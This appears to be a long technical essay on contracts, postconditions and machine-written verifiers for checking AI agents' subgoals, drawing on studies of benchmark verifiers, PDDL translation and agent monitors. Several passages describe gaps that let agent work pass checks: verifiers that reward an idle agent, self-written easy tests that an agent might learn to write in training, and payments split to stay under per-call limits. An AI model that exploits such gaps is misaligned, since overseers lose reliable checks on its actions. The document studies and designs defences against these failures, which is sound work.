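Results were much more uneven when programmers had no such method. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues had 24 programmers write checks for an aerospace program, first from its requirements alone and then with the code in front of them. Some programmers' checks were far more effective than others'. Some potentially useful checks were in the wrong place, and there were many false alarms. Yet the checks also revealed faults that researchers had missed when they compared the outputs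 of 28 versions of the program on a million inputs, apparently because a check can examine intermediate results. This is a reason to check an agent's subgoals as well as its final answer.

### Proofs of the wrong condition

A proof can show that a program meets its specification on every run, but not that the specification includes every requirement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data on several servers and are supposed to stay consistent when messages get lost or servers crash. The researchers found 16 bugs: two in the specifications, three in the verification tools, and 11 in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

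One of the specification bugs was a missing clause. Computers often resend a request when they get no reply, so a server should recognise the duplicate and not carry it out again. Otherwise, a customer owed a $50 refund could receive $100. IronFleet's code handled duplicates correctly, but its specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because in their view they had never set out to prove that the program handled duplicates, and they added a comment to clarify this.

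The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second user who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The test was supposed to check that the photo was there, but it checked the post again. It had already established that the post said "Uploaded", so the assertion could never fail.

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions. Verdi's server, for example, relied on each request arriving in one piece and crashed if only part of one arrived. Soteria's proofs depend on similar assumptions about tools, and its run-time checks can miss a wrong assumption if the tool's postcondition is incomplete.

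Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the proofs worked as intended. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the hardest part to get right, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. Antithesis, which sells software testing and so has an interest in the matter, also calls formal verification a great starting point but warns that specifications are rarely complete.

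### Planting faults

Nobody can list everything a postcondition misses, but a tester can estimate how much it misses by planting faults. The tester starts with a correct result, makes n copies with one deliberate error in each, and runs the check on all of them. If the check rejects k of them, its score is k/n. The tester should also run the check on correct results that differ in harmless ways, because a check that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the faulty copies alone.

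The five outcomes in the table for the database contract can serve as planted faults. The original postcondition catches one of the five, or 20%, and each added clause catches one more. The full contract's score of 100% is weak evidence that it is complete, because each clause was written to exclude one of these outcomes. Adding the unwanted emails to customers as a sixth fault would lower the score to 83%, unless the checker also covers the mail server.

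The score also depends on the mix of faults. With ten more faults that each leave a few old records behind, the original postcondition would catch 11 of 15, or 73%, without being any better. The missed faults are more useful than the percentage, since each may point to a missing clause.

Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet with a tool that disables pieces of code at random and checks whether the program still passes verification. Finding a change equivalent to the seven-line one took the tool an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function. They also recommend giving the verifier something it should reject. One of the bugs they found made IronFleet's tools report every program as verified when the prover had crashed, and checking a single false statement would have exposed it.

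### Checks on agents' work

The same method shows how complete the checks on AI agents are. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes verifiers, programs that judge whether an agent has done its task. They needed trustworthy verdicts to evaluate it against, so they first tested the official verifiers of several benchmarks.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its verifiers can compare the final database with the one a reference solution produces, check for expected tool calls, and search the agent's messages for required information. Each task uses only some of these checks.

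For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, Zhang and colleagues made wrong solutions, called near-misses, by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly. They also made harmless variants, for instance by adding a lookup that changes nothing, and included an agent that does nothing at all. The results were:

| Official verifier | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Caught every near-miss | 89 |
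| Rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Could not reject the idle agent by comparing databases | 24 |

On the 33 tasks, the verifiers caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. No verifier rejected a harmless variant.

In the 24 remaining tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, presumably because the agent should refuse the request or only answer a question. On 23 of these tasks, the only check was a comparison of the final database with the correct one, so an agent that did nothing got full marks, just as it would have for explaining the airline's policy to the customer.

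These figures don't measure how often real agents' mistakes get through. Zhang and colleagues made the near-misses mechanically, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. But the people who wrote these verifiers could compare each result with a known correct one, a big advantage that someone writing a postcondition for a new subgoal usually doesn't have.

The other benchmarks had similar gaps. In DeepSWE, where agents make changes to software, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to an otherwise correct solution that was missing one block of changes. In Agents' Last Exam, one task involves processing customers' transactions, and the verifier checks five totals but not which customer each transaction belongs to. An agent could assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and get full marks. The postcondition for `merge_right` had much the same weakness, since it checked the length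 of the list but not its order.

A solution with a planted fault can pass the tests because it is still correct. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Fifteen of the 44 had the same effect as the correct solution, for example because the alteration had removed only a printed message. Zhang and colleagues examined the other 29 by hand and found that 19 still met every requirement and 10 were wrong.

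Stricter tests aren't always better either. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A stronger postcondition has to exclude more wrong results without excluding right ones. That is harder when a subgoal has many acceptable outcomes, such as answering a complaint, than when it has only one, such as merging two lists at a given point.

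### Listing what may change

Full postconditions seem to be the right response in a well-modelled domain. Five weeks of work more than doubled the number of faults found in a library that people had used for over 20 years. A customer database is also fairly easy to model, and the postcondition L′ = L − O takes one line. But Polikarpova and colleagues tested only data structures, which have unusually clean mathematical descriptions, and they warn that other kinds of program may be harder. For something like a flight scheduler, they suggest starting with a partial model.

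It helps to write the frame condition as a list of what may change, as `modify` does, instead of what may not. In the database example, the agent may only remove the records in O from the live table and add copies of them to the archive. This protects last year's archive and the backup schedule even if nobody thinks of them, whereas Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraints protect only the conditions somebody thought to list.

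A gap in a list of forbidden changes leads to a missed violation, while a gap in a list of permitted changes stops the agent from doing part of its job. As with the airline formulas, people are more likely to notice the wrongly blocked action. That is usually the safer mistake, though it can do harm when the agent's work is urgent.

A list of permitted changes is also easier to enforce. The company can give the agent a database account that can delete only the records in O and can add to the archive but not overwrite it. Weng and colleagues call a condition enforced this way capability-bound. The checker then has far fewer unexpected changes to look for.

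The list has to be specific, however. "The agent may change the live table" would permit it to delete all 10,000 records, just as `modify sequence` by itself would let `merge_right` scramble the sequence. The contract still needs a postcondition for the things that may change. Permissions also don't cover indirect effects, so a permitted deletion could still trigger the closing notices to 1,200 customers. An agent could also send the customer list to a stranger without changing any table, so the company has to limit what the agent can read and send as well as what it can change.

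This is manageable for archiving old records, where the agent needs only a few narrow permissions. Narrow permissions help much less when the agent answers customers' emails, because it must have permission to send messages, and that permission covers misleading replies as well as honest ones.

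## Predicates inferred or written by machines

Five person-weeks is a reasonable amount of time to spend specifying a library that people will use for decades, but few operators will spend even seven minutes on each subgoal that an agent invents and then discards. If such subgoals are to have contracts, machines will have to write most of the contracts. Researchers have worked on this for more than twenty years, first by inferring conditions from running programs and more recently by asking language models to write them.

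### Conditions inferred from running programs

Daikon, the best-known inference tool, runs a program on its tests, records the values of variables whenever a routine starts or ends, and proposes conditions that were true every time. If a routine computes absolute values and its results were 3, 0 and 7, Daikon can correctly propose that the result is never negative. If the tests never produced a 0, it can propose that the result is at least 1, which is wrong but fits every run.

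Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Programmer-Written and Automatically Inferred Contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 Eiffel classes that already had contracts. Daikon produced about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but found only about 60% of the programmers' own clauses. About a third of the clauses it proposed were incorrect or irrelevant. It was therefore useful for adding to the programmers' contracts, but couldn't replace them.

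Daikon did worse on larger programs. In *Are My Invariants Valid?*, Hellendoorn, Devanbu and colleagues (2019) had two experienced programmers judge each of the 499 conditions that Daikon proposed for 35 routines from seven C# projects. Only 30% were valid, while 40% were incorrect and 30% had nothing to do with the routine.

One of the routines adds an amount to a counter. Daikon correctly proposed that the counter must exist. It also proposed that the counter must be 0 beforehand, because the tests never used the same counter twice. If a programmer had enabled that precondition in a live system, it would have rejected the second use of every counter. For another routine, Daikon proposed that every entry in a list of permitted names was either "Name" or "ToString", because the tests used no others.

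More testing might not help much. These projects were already well tested, and Hellendoorn and colleagues argue that the state of a large program is too complex for its tests to cover. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict from the source code whether a proposed condition is plausible. To get training examples, they ran a random tenth of each project's tests, repeated this 100 times with a new sample each time, and labelled a condition invalid if it held in only some of the runs. The network ranked Daikon's proposals fairly well, but nearly all the valid ones were very simple conditions, such as "this object exists", which programmers already write often.

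Even with better filtering, an inferred contract describes what a program does, including its bugs. If a tool inferred a contract from runs of the faulty Eiffel routine `merge_right`, which put letters in the wrong place, the contract would require the wrong order and report a violation when somebody fixed the bug. A person who reads the proposed contracts may notice the mistake, but a checker that adopts them automatically will enforce it.

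An agent's newly invented subgoal has no earlier runs to infer a contract from, so inference can only help with the tools that the agent uses. If a refund tool has handled thousands of requests without issuing a refund above $400, the inferred contract may cap refunds at $400, whether or not the company has such a policy. Inference can also miss a correct rule if agents have broken it in the past. Daikon drops a condition after a single counterexample, so if an agent once issued a refund without checking for a duplicate charge, the inferred contract won't require that check. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested acted too early in more than a third of their runs, so their logs would contain many such counterexamples.

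### False alarms

A wrong condition does no harm until a monitor enforces it. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good Are the Specs?*, monitored the tests of 200 open-source Java projects against 182 hand-written specifications of the standard Java library and 17 that tools had mined from existing programs. About 83% of the 652 violations they inspected for the hand-written specifications were false alarms, as were about 98% of a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones.

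A typical rule of this kind requires a program to check whether a list has another item before fetching the next one. When a list is already known to have three items, a program can safely fetch all three without checking, even though this breaks the rule. The specifications still helped the researchers find and report 95 real bugs, 74 of which the developers soon fixed. A programmer looking for bugs may accept five false alarms for each real one, but a customer waiting for an agent to finish probably won't accept that many.

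These percentages are shares of the alarms, so they can be high even when a check is rarely wrong. Suppose 1% of an agent's subgoals are bad, and a check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 subgoals, the check catches 9 of the 10 bad ones and rejects about 20 of the 990 good ones. Roughly two in three alarms are then false, although the check is right 98% of the time.

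Long tasks make this worse. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of good subgoals, independently of the others, the probability that a task with 30 good subgoals passes untouched is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Almost half of all correctly performed tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5% per subgoal, only 21% would trigger none. For 95% of them to trigger none, the rate has to be below 0.2%.

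The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and they often won't be. If the checker has the wrong definition of an archive, it may reject several subgoals in one task and none in the next, so more tasks finish without a false alarm and the rest get several each. Even so, a false-alarm rate that is low enough for one check can be too high for an agent that faces dozens of them.

### Translating English into logic

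A language model can write a predicate for a subgoal that nobody has attempted before, which inference can't do. In the simplest case, a person says in English what should be true and the model translates it into a formula.

Much of the evidence comes from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which people describe a planning problem by listing the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 English descriptions paired with correct PDDL. Two correct translations can look quite different, for example when one states a fact that the other leaves implicit. The benchmark's program therefore turns each version into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure.

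On this test, a planner could read 96.1% of the translations by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and solve 94.4% of them, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In most cases the planner found a valid plan for something the user hadn't asked for. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues put the best specially trained model at 34.2% on the same benchmark and call specification the field's bottleneck. They warn that verifying a plan against a mistranslated specification gives false assurance.

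That warning still holds, but newer models have surpassed those figures. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 60 Planetarium problems. Each model could revise its translation up to twice after automatic checks and criticism from a language model. The table shows the share of translations equivalent to the correct one.

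| Model | Worked example in the prompt | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 98.3% | 100% |

GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts were about as poor as GPT-4o's, so the 60 problems don't seem unusually easy. The improvement came mostly from better models, and revision added little.

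The true error rate is less clear for problems that involve durations or quantities. It could be low or high, because there was no test of whether those translations were equivalent to the reference. The checks accepted 93% to 100% of the translations by the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. Exact matching can reject correct translations. On the Planetarium problems without a worked example, all of Opus 4.7's final translations were equivalent to the correct one, but only 76.7% matched it exactly.

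Models can also handle goals written by ordinary people. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games, most of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates, and the correct response was to report this. Six models from 2025 gave the right answer 92% to 96% of the time.

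Across the six models, a model produced a formula for a goal that had no correct formula in 18 cases, and rejected a goal that did have one in 9. The first error was much more common with an earlier prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. This error matters a lot for agents, because a model that translates "merge the duplicate customers" anyway may produce a formula that only checks for matching names and addresses, the condition that led to the younger J. Smith losing his account.

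In these studies, the English mostly contained all the information the formula needed. Rosa and colleagues point out that many of their descriptions were already close in structure to PDDL. Translation of that sort looks nearly solved for simple problems. But if a user tells an agent to free up space without saying that last year's archive must be kept, no translation of the request will include that requirement, so somebody has to think of it.

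### Specifications derived from an instruction

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) tries to supply some of what the user leaves out. Before the agent acts, a language model turns the user's instruction into a goal with parameters and safety requirements, written in the logic language Prolog. A second model breaks the goal into tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition, and lists risky patterns to watch for in the agent's commands. The system refuses `rm -rf /`, which would delete everything on a computer, and requires the user's consent for the milder `rm -rf`.

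Before each action, a Prolog program checks that earlier steps have established the precondition. It treats a step's postcondition as established once the step has completed, without testing the result. The only automatic check on the specification itself is that its syntax is valid.

Batole and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The resulting plan has two steps:

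1. Check the balance. There is no precondition, and the postcondition is that the balance is known.
2. Transfer $500 to Alice. The precondition is that the balance is known, and the user must confirm the details.

Neither step requires the balance to exceed $1,000. The first model recorded that threshold as a parameter of the goal, but no condition the checker tests includes it. With a balance of $600, the transfer would meet its precondition, and only an attentive user would stop it. The example may be simplified for the paper, but it illustrates well how a derived specification can omit the one clause the user cared about even when the Prolog is valid and every step looks sensible.

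On 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, RefineAct cut the share of runs with a safety failure from 77% to 39%. The average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Safety failures fell most for agents that write software, from 88% to 40%, probably because dangerous terminal commands are easy to recognise from their text. Agents that control smart homes and robots still had safety failures in 48% of runs.

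These results probably overstate what the specifications did. The paper gives the agent's model as o1 in one place and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in another, so the two sets of runs may not have used the same model. RefineAct also inserts the user's confirmation and a statement of approval into the record of the run. GPT-4o scored the runs from that record, so some risky actions may have looked authorised. All three models date from 2024, so a current model would probably write better specifications and need less correction.

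The checker sent back 27% of the agent's 1,081 proposed actions for revision, usually because a precondition was missing or the agent had declared the task finished too soon. It rejected fewer than 1% outright. Nobody compared the decisions with a correct specification, so it is unknown how many of the 27% were false alarms.

### Tests written for each piece of work

Two other systems allow such a comparison, because the researchers knew which results were correct. The first is VeriMAP, in which a planning model writes tests for each subtask and a cheaper model does the work. With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the worker, Xu and colleagues counted missed violations and false alarms for VeriMAP and for the version with a general-purpose verifier.

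| Tasks | VeriMAP, missed violations | VeriMAP, false alarms | General verifier, missed violations | General verifier, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 21.2% | 4.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Easier programming | 2.1% | 18.6% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Hard programming | 23.0% | 21.6% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| School mathematics | 6.4% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 55.4% | 1.0% | 65.4% | 1.4% |

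Specific tests helped most with programming, where a program can run the code and compare outputs, but they also rejected a lot of correct code. The general verifier rarely rejected correct code, but it seems to have accepted every wrong answer on the hard problems.

One of the olympiad problems shows what a specific test can add. It asks for a value of x that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of a. Collecting the terms with a gives:

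a(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) + (x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) = 0

The first bracket is 0 when x is 2 or −2, so a disappears, and the worker offered both values. For x = 2, the second bracket is 16 and the equation is false, as required. For x = −2, the second bracket is also 0, so the equation is true for every a, the opposite of what was required. The general verifier accepted −2, but a Python test that VeriMAP's planner had written for that step exposed the mistake, and the worker corrected it.

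Most wrong answers in mathematics still passed the tests. If the percentages in the table are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, about 59% of VeriMAP's olympiad answers were wrong and 55% were wrong but passed, so the tests stopped only about one wrong final answer in 17. This is partly because VeriMAP keeps revising until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts, which leaves mostly errors that the tests can't detect. A final answer that passes after several attempts therefore deserves less confidence than one that passes at once.

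The second system, Veritas, writes a verifier for a whole task. It sees the task and the initial state of the files or database, but neither a correct solution nor any attempt at one. Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers, after removing tasks and attempts where they found the official verdict unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

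κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half of the attempts are correct and the verifier passes half of all attempts, a kappa of 0.79 corresponds to agreement on 89% of attempts, and 0.47 to agreement on 73%. The researchers counted a missing verdict as an error.

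The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, that received only a description of the file to write. All of them used GLM-5.2, a 2026 model.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Seven ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | −0.04 to 0.39 |
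| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | −0.20 to 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues developed Veritas on tasks from the first two benchmarks, so results on the last two better indicate how it would perform on new tasks. A stronger model doesn't necessarily help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Veritas scored 0.28 on Terminal-Bench, slightly below Codex at 0.31. On τ²-bench's 47 banking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no verifiers with Veritas and only two with Codex.

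The generated verifiers erred mostly by rejecting correct work, whereas the official verifiers more often accepted bad work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. This is partly because a model that writes a verifier without seeing any attempts tends to guess what a correct one will look like. In one task, verifiers written with two other models required an exact answer that the models had guessed, so they rejected the reference solution.

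Veritas counters this with nine short principles, including that a check should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Without them, its kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same agent program reached with no help. The model could still consult a library of 19,603 rules about finance, law, airlines and banking, but it used them to write more assertions, which rejected more correct work.

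A verifier for a subgoal would probably be less reliable than these figures suggest. On τ²-bench, Veritas received the task author's statement of what each task was meant to test. No such statement exists for a subgoal that an agent invents halfway through a session.

### When one model sets the subgoal and writes its test

All of these error rates are for tests of someone else's task. An agent that writes the test for its own subgoal can make the same mistake in both the work and the test. Suppose the company in the database example wants to archive customers who have been inactive for seven years, and the agent takes "older than seven years" to mean accounts opened more than seven years ago. It will remove long-standing customers who are still active from the live table. If the same model then writes the postcondition, it will probably test the opening date, and the deletion will pass.

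The test can still detect some mistakes in carrying out the subgoal. If the command stops partway and leaves 40 records behind, the count will reveal it. But the test can't detect a mistake in choosing or interpreting the subgoal.

The size of the loss depends on how often the two mistakes coincide. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of its tasks, and a test written from the correct reading would always expose this. If the test's author also misreads 5% of tasks, independently, both misread 0.25% of tasks. But if the author repeats the agent's misreading four times out of five, 4% of tasks go wrong undetected. The test then exposes 20% of the agent's errors instead of 95%.

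There is little direct evidence on which of these is closer to the truth for language models. The nearest comes from Rosa and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1-mini both to write translations and to criticise them. They checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and found 13 correct, barely better than chance. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small and the model old and weak, and the false rejections suggest that it was a poor critic in general rather than one that shared the translator's blind spots. The stronger models made fewer errors, but in the GPT-5.5 runs without a worked example, 4 of 59 final translations were wrong, and all 4 had passed every check, including the critic.

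Having a different model write the test should help, provided it works from the right text. VeriMAP separates the planner from the worker, so the tests can catch the worker's mistakes, but if the planner misunderstands the task, both its instructions and its tests will contain the same error. A second model that reads only the agent's mistaken subgoal, "delete accounts opened more than seven years ago", will write a test that matches the subgoal but not what the user asked for. It needs the user's original request, which RefineAct uses as its starting point.

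Even then, two models trained on similar text may resolve an ambiguous phrase the same way. Only the person who wrote "older than seven years" knows what it was supposed to mean, so some of the systems that Dantas and colleagues survey prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. This reduces mistranslations but doesn't eliminate them, and it works only if the model detects the ambiguity.

Training could make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues note that a system that improves itself against a flawed verifier will learn to exploit the flaw. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests it wrote itself could learn to write easy ones. This is a reason to keep the test author separate from the agent, even when the agent would write better tests.

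Running a new test before the work begins is an easy safeguard. Veritas does this with some of its verifiers, and if one accepts the initial state, Veritas rewrites it once. In the database example, "no live record is older than seven years" should fail at the start, when 1,200 live records are older than that, and a test that passes then isn't measuring the deletion. This check catches empty tests but not misreadings, because a test that looked at opening dates by mistake would also fail at the start and pass at the end.

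Human review can catch a misreading if the reviewer understands the test. Anyone who compared RefineAct's two steps with the instruction about Alice would probably notice that the $1,000 was missing. A formula with nested quantifiers is much harder to compare with a sentence, so it may be better to show the reviewer some of its consequences, such as the names of ten customers whose records the agent is about to delete. A manager who sees that three of them placed orders last week can tell that the predicate is wrong without reading it.

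Reviewing every subgoal in this way would bring back the work that automation was supposed to remove. An operator can reserve this review for subgoals that delete data, spend money or send messages outside the company, and accept machine-written tests for the rest. The operator then has to list in advance which tools can do those things, but can write that list once.

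## When every subgoal passes and the plan is still unsafe

Even if the test for each subgoal is correct, several subgoals can do harm together. By Hoare's rule of composition, the contracts for two subgoals A and B add up to a contract for the whole:

If {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q}, then {P} A; B {Q}.

A has to establish R, and R must still be true when B starts. In Hoare's programs, R stayed true because B starts as soon as A finishes and nothing else can change the variables. But an agent may do many other things between two subgoals, while staff and other agents change the same data.

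### Two acceptable deletions

Suppose the agent in the database example has copied the 1,200 old records to the archive, but the disk is still nearly full. It sets itself two more subgoals:

- Delete the archive copy to save space. The precondition is that the live table contains all 1,200 records.
- Delete the old records from the live table. The precondition is that the archive job has finished.

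The agent first deletes the archive copy. This step passes its contract because the live table still contains everything. The agent then deletes the old live records. This step also passes because the archive job did finish, but together the two deletions have lost the company 1,200 records.

Neither step breaks Hoare's rule. "The archive job has finished" is a statement about the past, so nothing the agent does later can make it false. The rule correctly implies that no live record will be older than seven years. But the deletion was safe only if a copy of each record still existed, and a finished job is evidence of that only until somebody deletes the copies.

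If the steps had run in the opposite order, the company would have lost nothing. The precondition for deleting the archive copy describes the current contents of the live table, so it would have been false once the old live records were gone.

Soteria's airline formula has the same weakness, since it requires only that an earlier check showed the flight had not been flown. If the agent checks at 9:00, the plane takes off at 9:05, and the agent cancels the reservation at 9:10, the cancellation still satisfies the formula.

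### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to test the current state instead of a past event. The precondition for the live deletion becomes "the archive contains a readable, identical copy of every old record", which is false once the archive copy is gone. But if two agents perform the deletions at the same time, both checks can pass before either deletion starts, much as in Meyer's example of the queue that fills up between the check and the insertion, so the checker has to lock the records until the deletion finishes. The repair also covers only subgoals whose preconditions mention the copies. An agent that later clears a folder of "temporary files" may delete the archive without triggering any check on customer records.

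Another repair is to turn the earlier `dont-disturb` constraint into an invariant over the whole task, so that every old record must always be in the live table or the archive. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the invariant would still hold afterwards. It blocks whichever deletion comes second, and it also protects the archive from the folder clean-up, because the check doesn't depend on what the subgoal is for. The monitor must either predict the effect of each action or run the action in a transaction it can undo. The invariant can also be too strict, for example when a customer asks the company to erase their data everywhere.

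The remaining option is to verify the whole plan before the agent starts. The verifier can determine that the records begin in both the archive and the live table, then exist only in the live table, then nowhere. It can reject the plan while both copies still exist, whereas checking the invariant at runtime stops the agent only after the archive copy is gone. But the verifier still needs the invariant. Without it, the plan passes, because its specification requires only that no live record be older than seven years. The verifier also needs an accurate description of what each step does, and it can't account for subgoals the agent adds later.

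| What happens | Past event | Current state | Invariant | Whole plan, with the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the archive copy, then the old live records | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Two agents make the two deletions at once | Missed | Missed without a lock | Missed without a lock | Caught if the plan covers both agents |
| After the live deletion, an unplanned clean-up deletes the archive | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed unless the agent submits a new plan |

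Of the three, the invariant seems to give the most benefit for the effort, because one line covers subgoals that nobody anticipated. Plan verification is worth adding when the early steps are hard to undo.

### Limits that add up

Suppose an agent is allowed to pay up to $500 on an invoice without approval. It receives an invoice for $1,800 and makes four payments of $450. If the checker tests only whether each payment is at most $500, all four pass. The agent may not be trying to evade the limit, since splitting a payment is a natural response to a message that the payment was too large.

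The test has to include earlier payments. If s is the amount already paid on the invoice and a is the proposed payment, the condition is s + a ≤ 500. The first payment passes, and the second fails because it would bring the total to $900.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with four short traces in which every call would be legitimate in another context. In one, the agent makes a third transfer when the limit is two. In another, it edits a customer's file after the file has passed a money-laundering check. ContrAgent caught all four violations and raised no false alarm on a trace that followed the rules. A guard that judges each call with no memory of earlier calls would catch none, but Xiao and colleagues constructed the traces that way, so the result doesn't show how often such violations occur.

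ContrAgent detects the third transfer by keeping a counter. Its predicates can count tool calls and tokens used, but none tracks a running sum of payments. An operator could cap the sum indirectly by allowing at most two payments of at most $250 each, but this would also block three payments of $100, which together are well within the limit.

A counter also has to cover everything that the limit covers. ContrAgent's counters belong to a single session, so an agent could stay within the limit in each of two sessions and exceed it overall. Two agents with separate counters could also exceed it together. The payment system is probably a better place to keep the total, because every payment has to go through it.

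Alternatively, the operator can divide the limit in advance. If five subgoals share a budget of $1,000 and each may spend $200, together they cannot exceed the budget, and the checker can test each one separately. This is less flexible, because a subgoal that needs $250 will fail even if the others spend nothing.

### Assumptions that have to stay true

A precondition describes the moment a step starts, but the live deletion depends on the archive copies continuing to exist. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) explains that computer scientists added rely and guarantee conditions to contracts for programs that run at the same time and share data. A rely condition states what an operation assumes about interference from others while it runs, and a guarantee condition states what the operation will do to the shared data.

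In the database example, the live deletion relies on nobody removing the archive copies, and the archive deletion can't guarantee that. A checker could find this conflict before either deletion starts by comparing the two contracts.

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, developed a more general version for industries such as car and aircraft manufacturing, where different suppliers build parts that have to work together. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of runs in which the surroundings behave as required, and the guarantee G is the set of runs in which the component delivers what it promises. A component M, described by the set of its possible runs, satisfies the contract if:

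M ∩ A ⊆ G

In other words, the assumption implies the guarantee, as in ContrAgent's contracts. Two contracts combine as follows, provided that each G already includes every run in which its own assumption fails:

- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined component has to keep both guarantees. Its surroundings have to meet both assumptions, except where one component already guarantees what the other assumes. The second half of the formula for A allows for this. For example, if the archive service guarantees that it keeps every copy, the agent's operator no longer has to ensure this. If each component satisfies its own contract, the two together satisfy the combined one.

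Components are incompatible if no environment can satisfy all their assumptions. The two deletions are incompatible in this sense, but only if their contracts say that the copies must *remain*. ContrAgent runs a related check on its library, testing whether all the contracts can apply and be satisfied together. The check would find no conflict if the live deletion assumed only that the archive job had finished. Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across several agents to future work.

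Under this definition, a component satisfies the contract whatever it does if the assumption holds in none of its runs, because M ∩ A is then empty and the empty set is a subset of every G. Suppose a contract assumes that the archive service is working and guarantees that the agent deletes no record without a copy. If the service crashes, an agent that deletes all 10,000 live records still satisfies the contract.

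Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, gives the example of a parking garage with robot valets. The contract assumes, among other things, that each valet can park and retrieve cars at a certain speed, and it guarantees a maximum waiting time. One car gets a flat tyre, so the valet assigned to it can't perform as assumed. The contract then allows all the other valets to abandon their work, which clearly nobody wanted.

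Phan-Minh proposes contracts that state in advance what the system must still guarantee when a particular assumption fails. For the database, this could be as simple as "if the archive service isn't working, delete nothing". It also helps to report a failed assumption separately from a satisfied guarantee, as ContrAgent does. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

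### Replacing a subgoal partway through

Agents often change their approach when something goes wrong, so a subgoal that passed may give way to one that nobody has checked. Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing's work on object-oriented programs in the 1990s gives a rule for such substitutions, which is close to Meyer's rule for subcontractors. A replacement with the contract {P′} B′ {Q′} can stand in for {P} B {Q} if:

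- P ⇒ P′, so the replacement demands no more than the original.
- Q′ ⇒ Q, so the replacement delivers no less.

The 2007 paper by Benveniste and colleagues defines a relation between assume-guarantee contracts called dominance. One contract dominates another if it assumes less and promises more, so any component that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A checker can therefore approve replacing a contract with one that dominates it, without rechecking the rest of the plan.

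Suppose the archive service is down, and the agent decides to export the old records to a spreadsheet on a shared drive instead. The original subgoal needed a working archive and delivered identical copies. The export fails both conditions because it needs permission to write to the shared drive and leaves out the customers' scanned documents.

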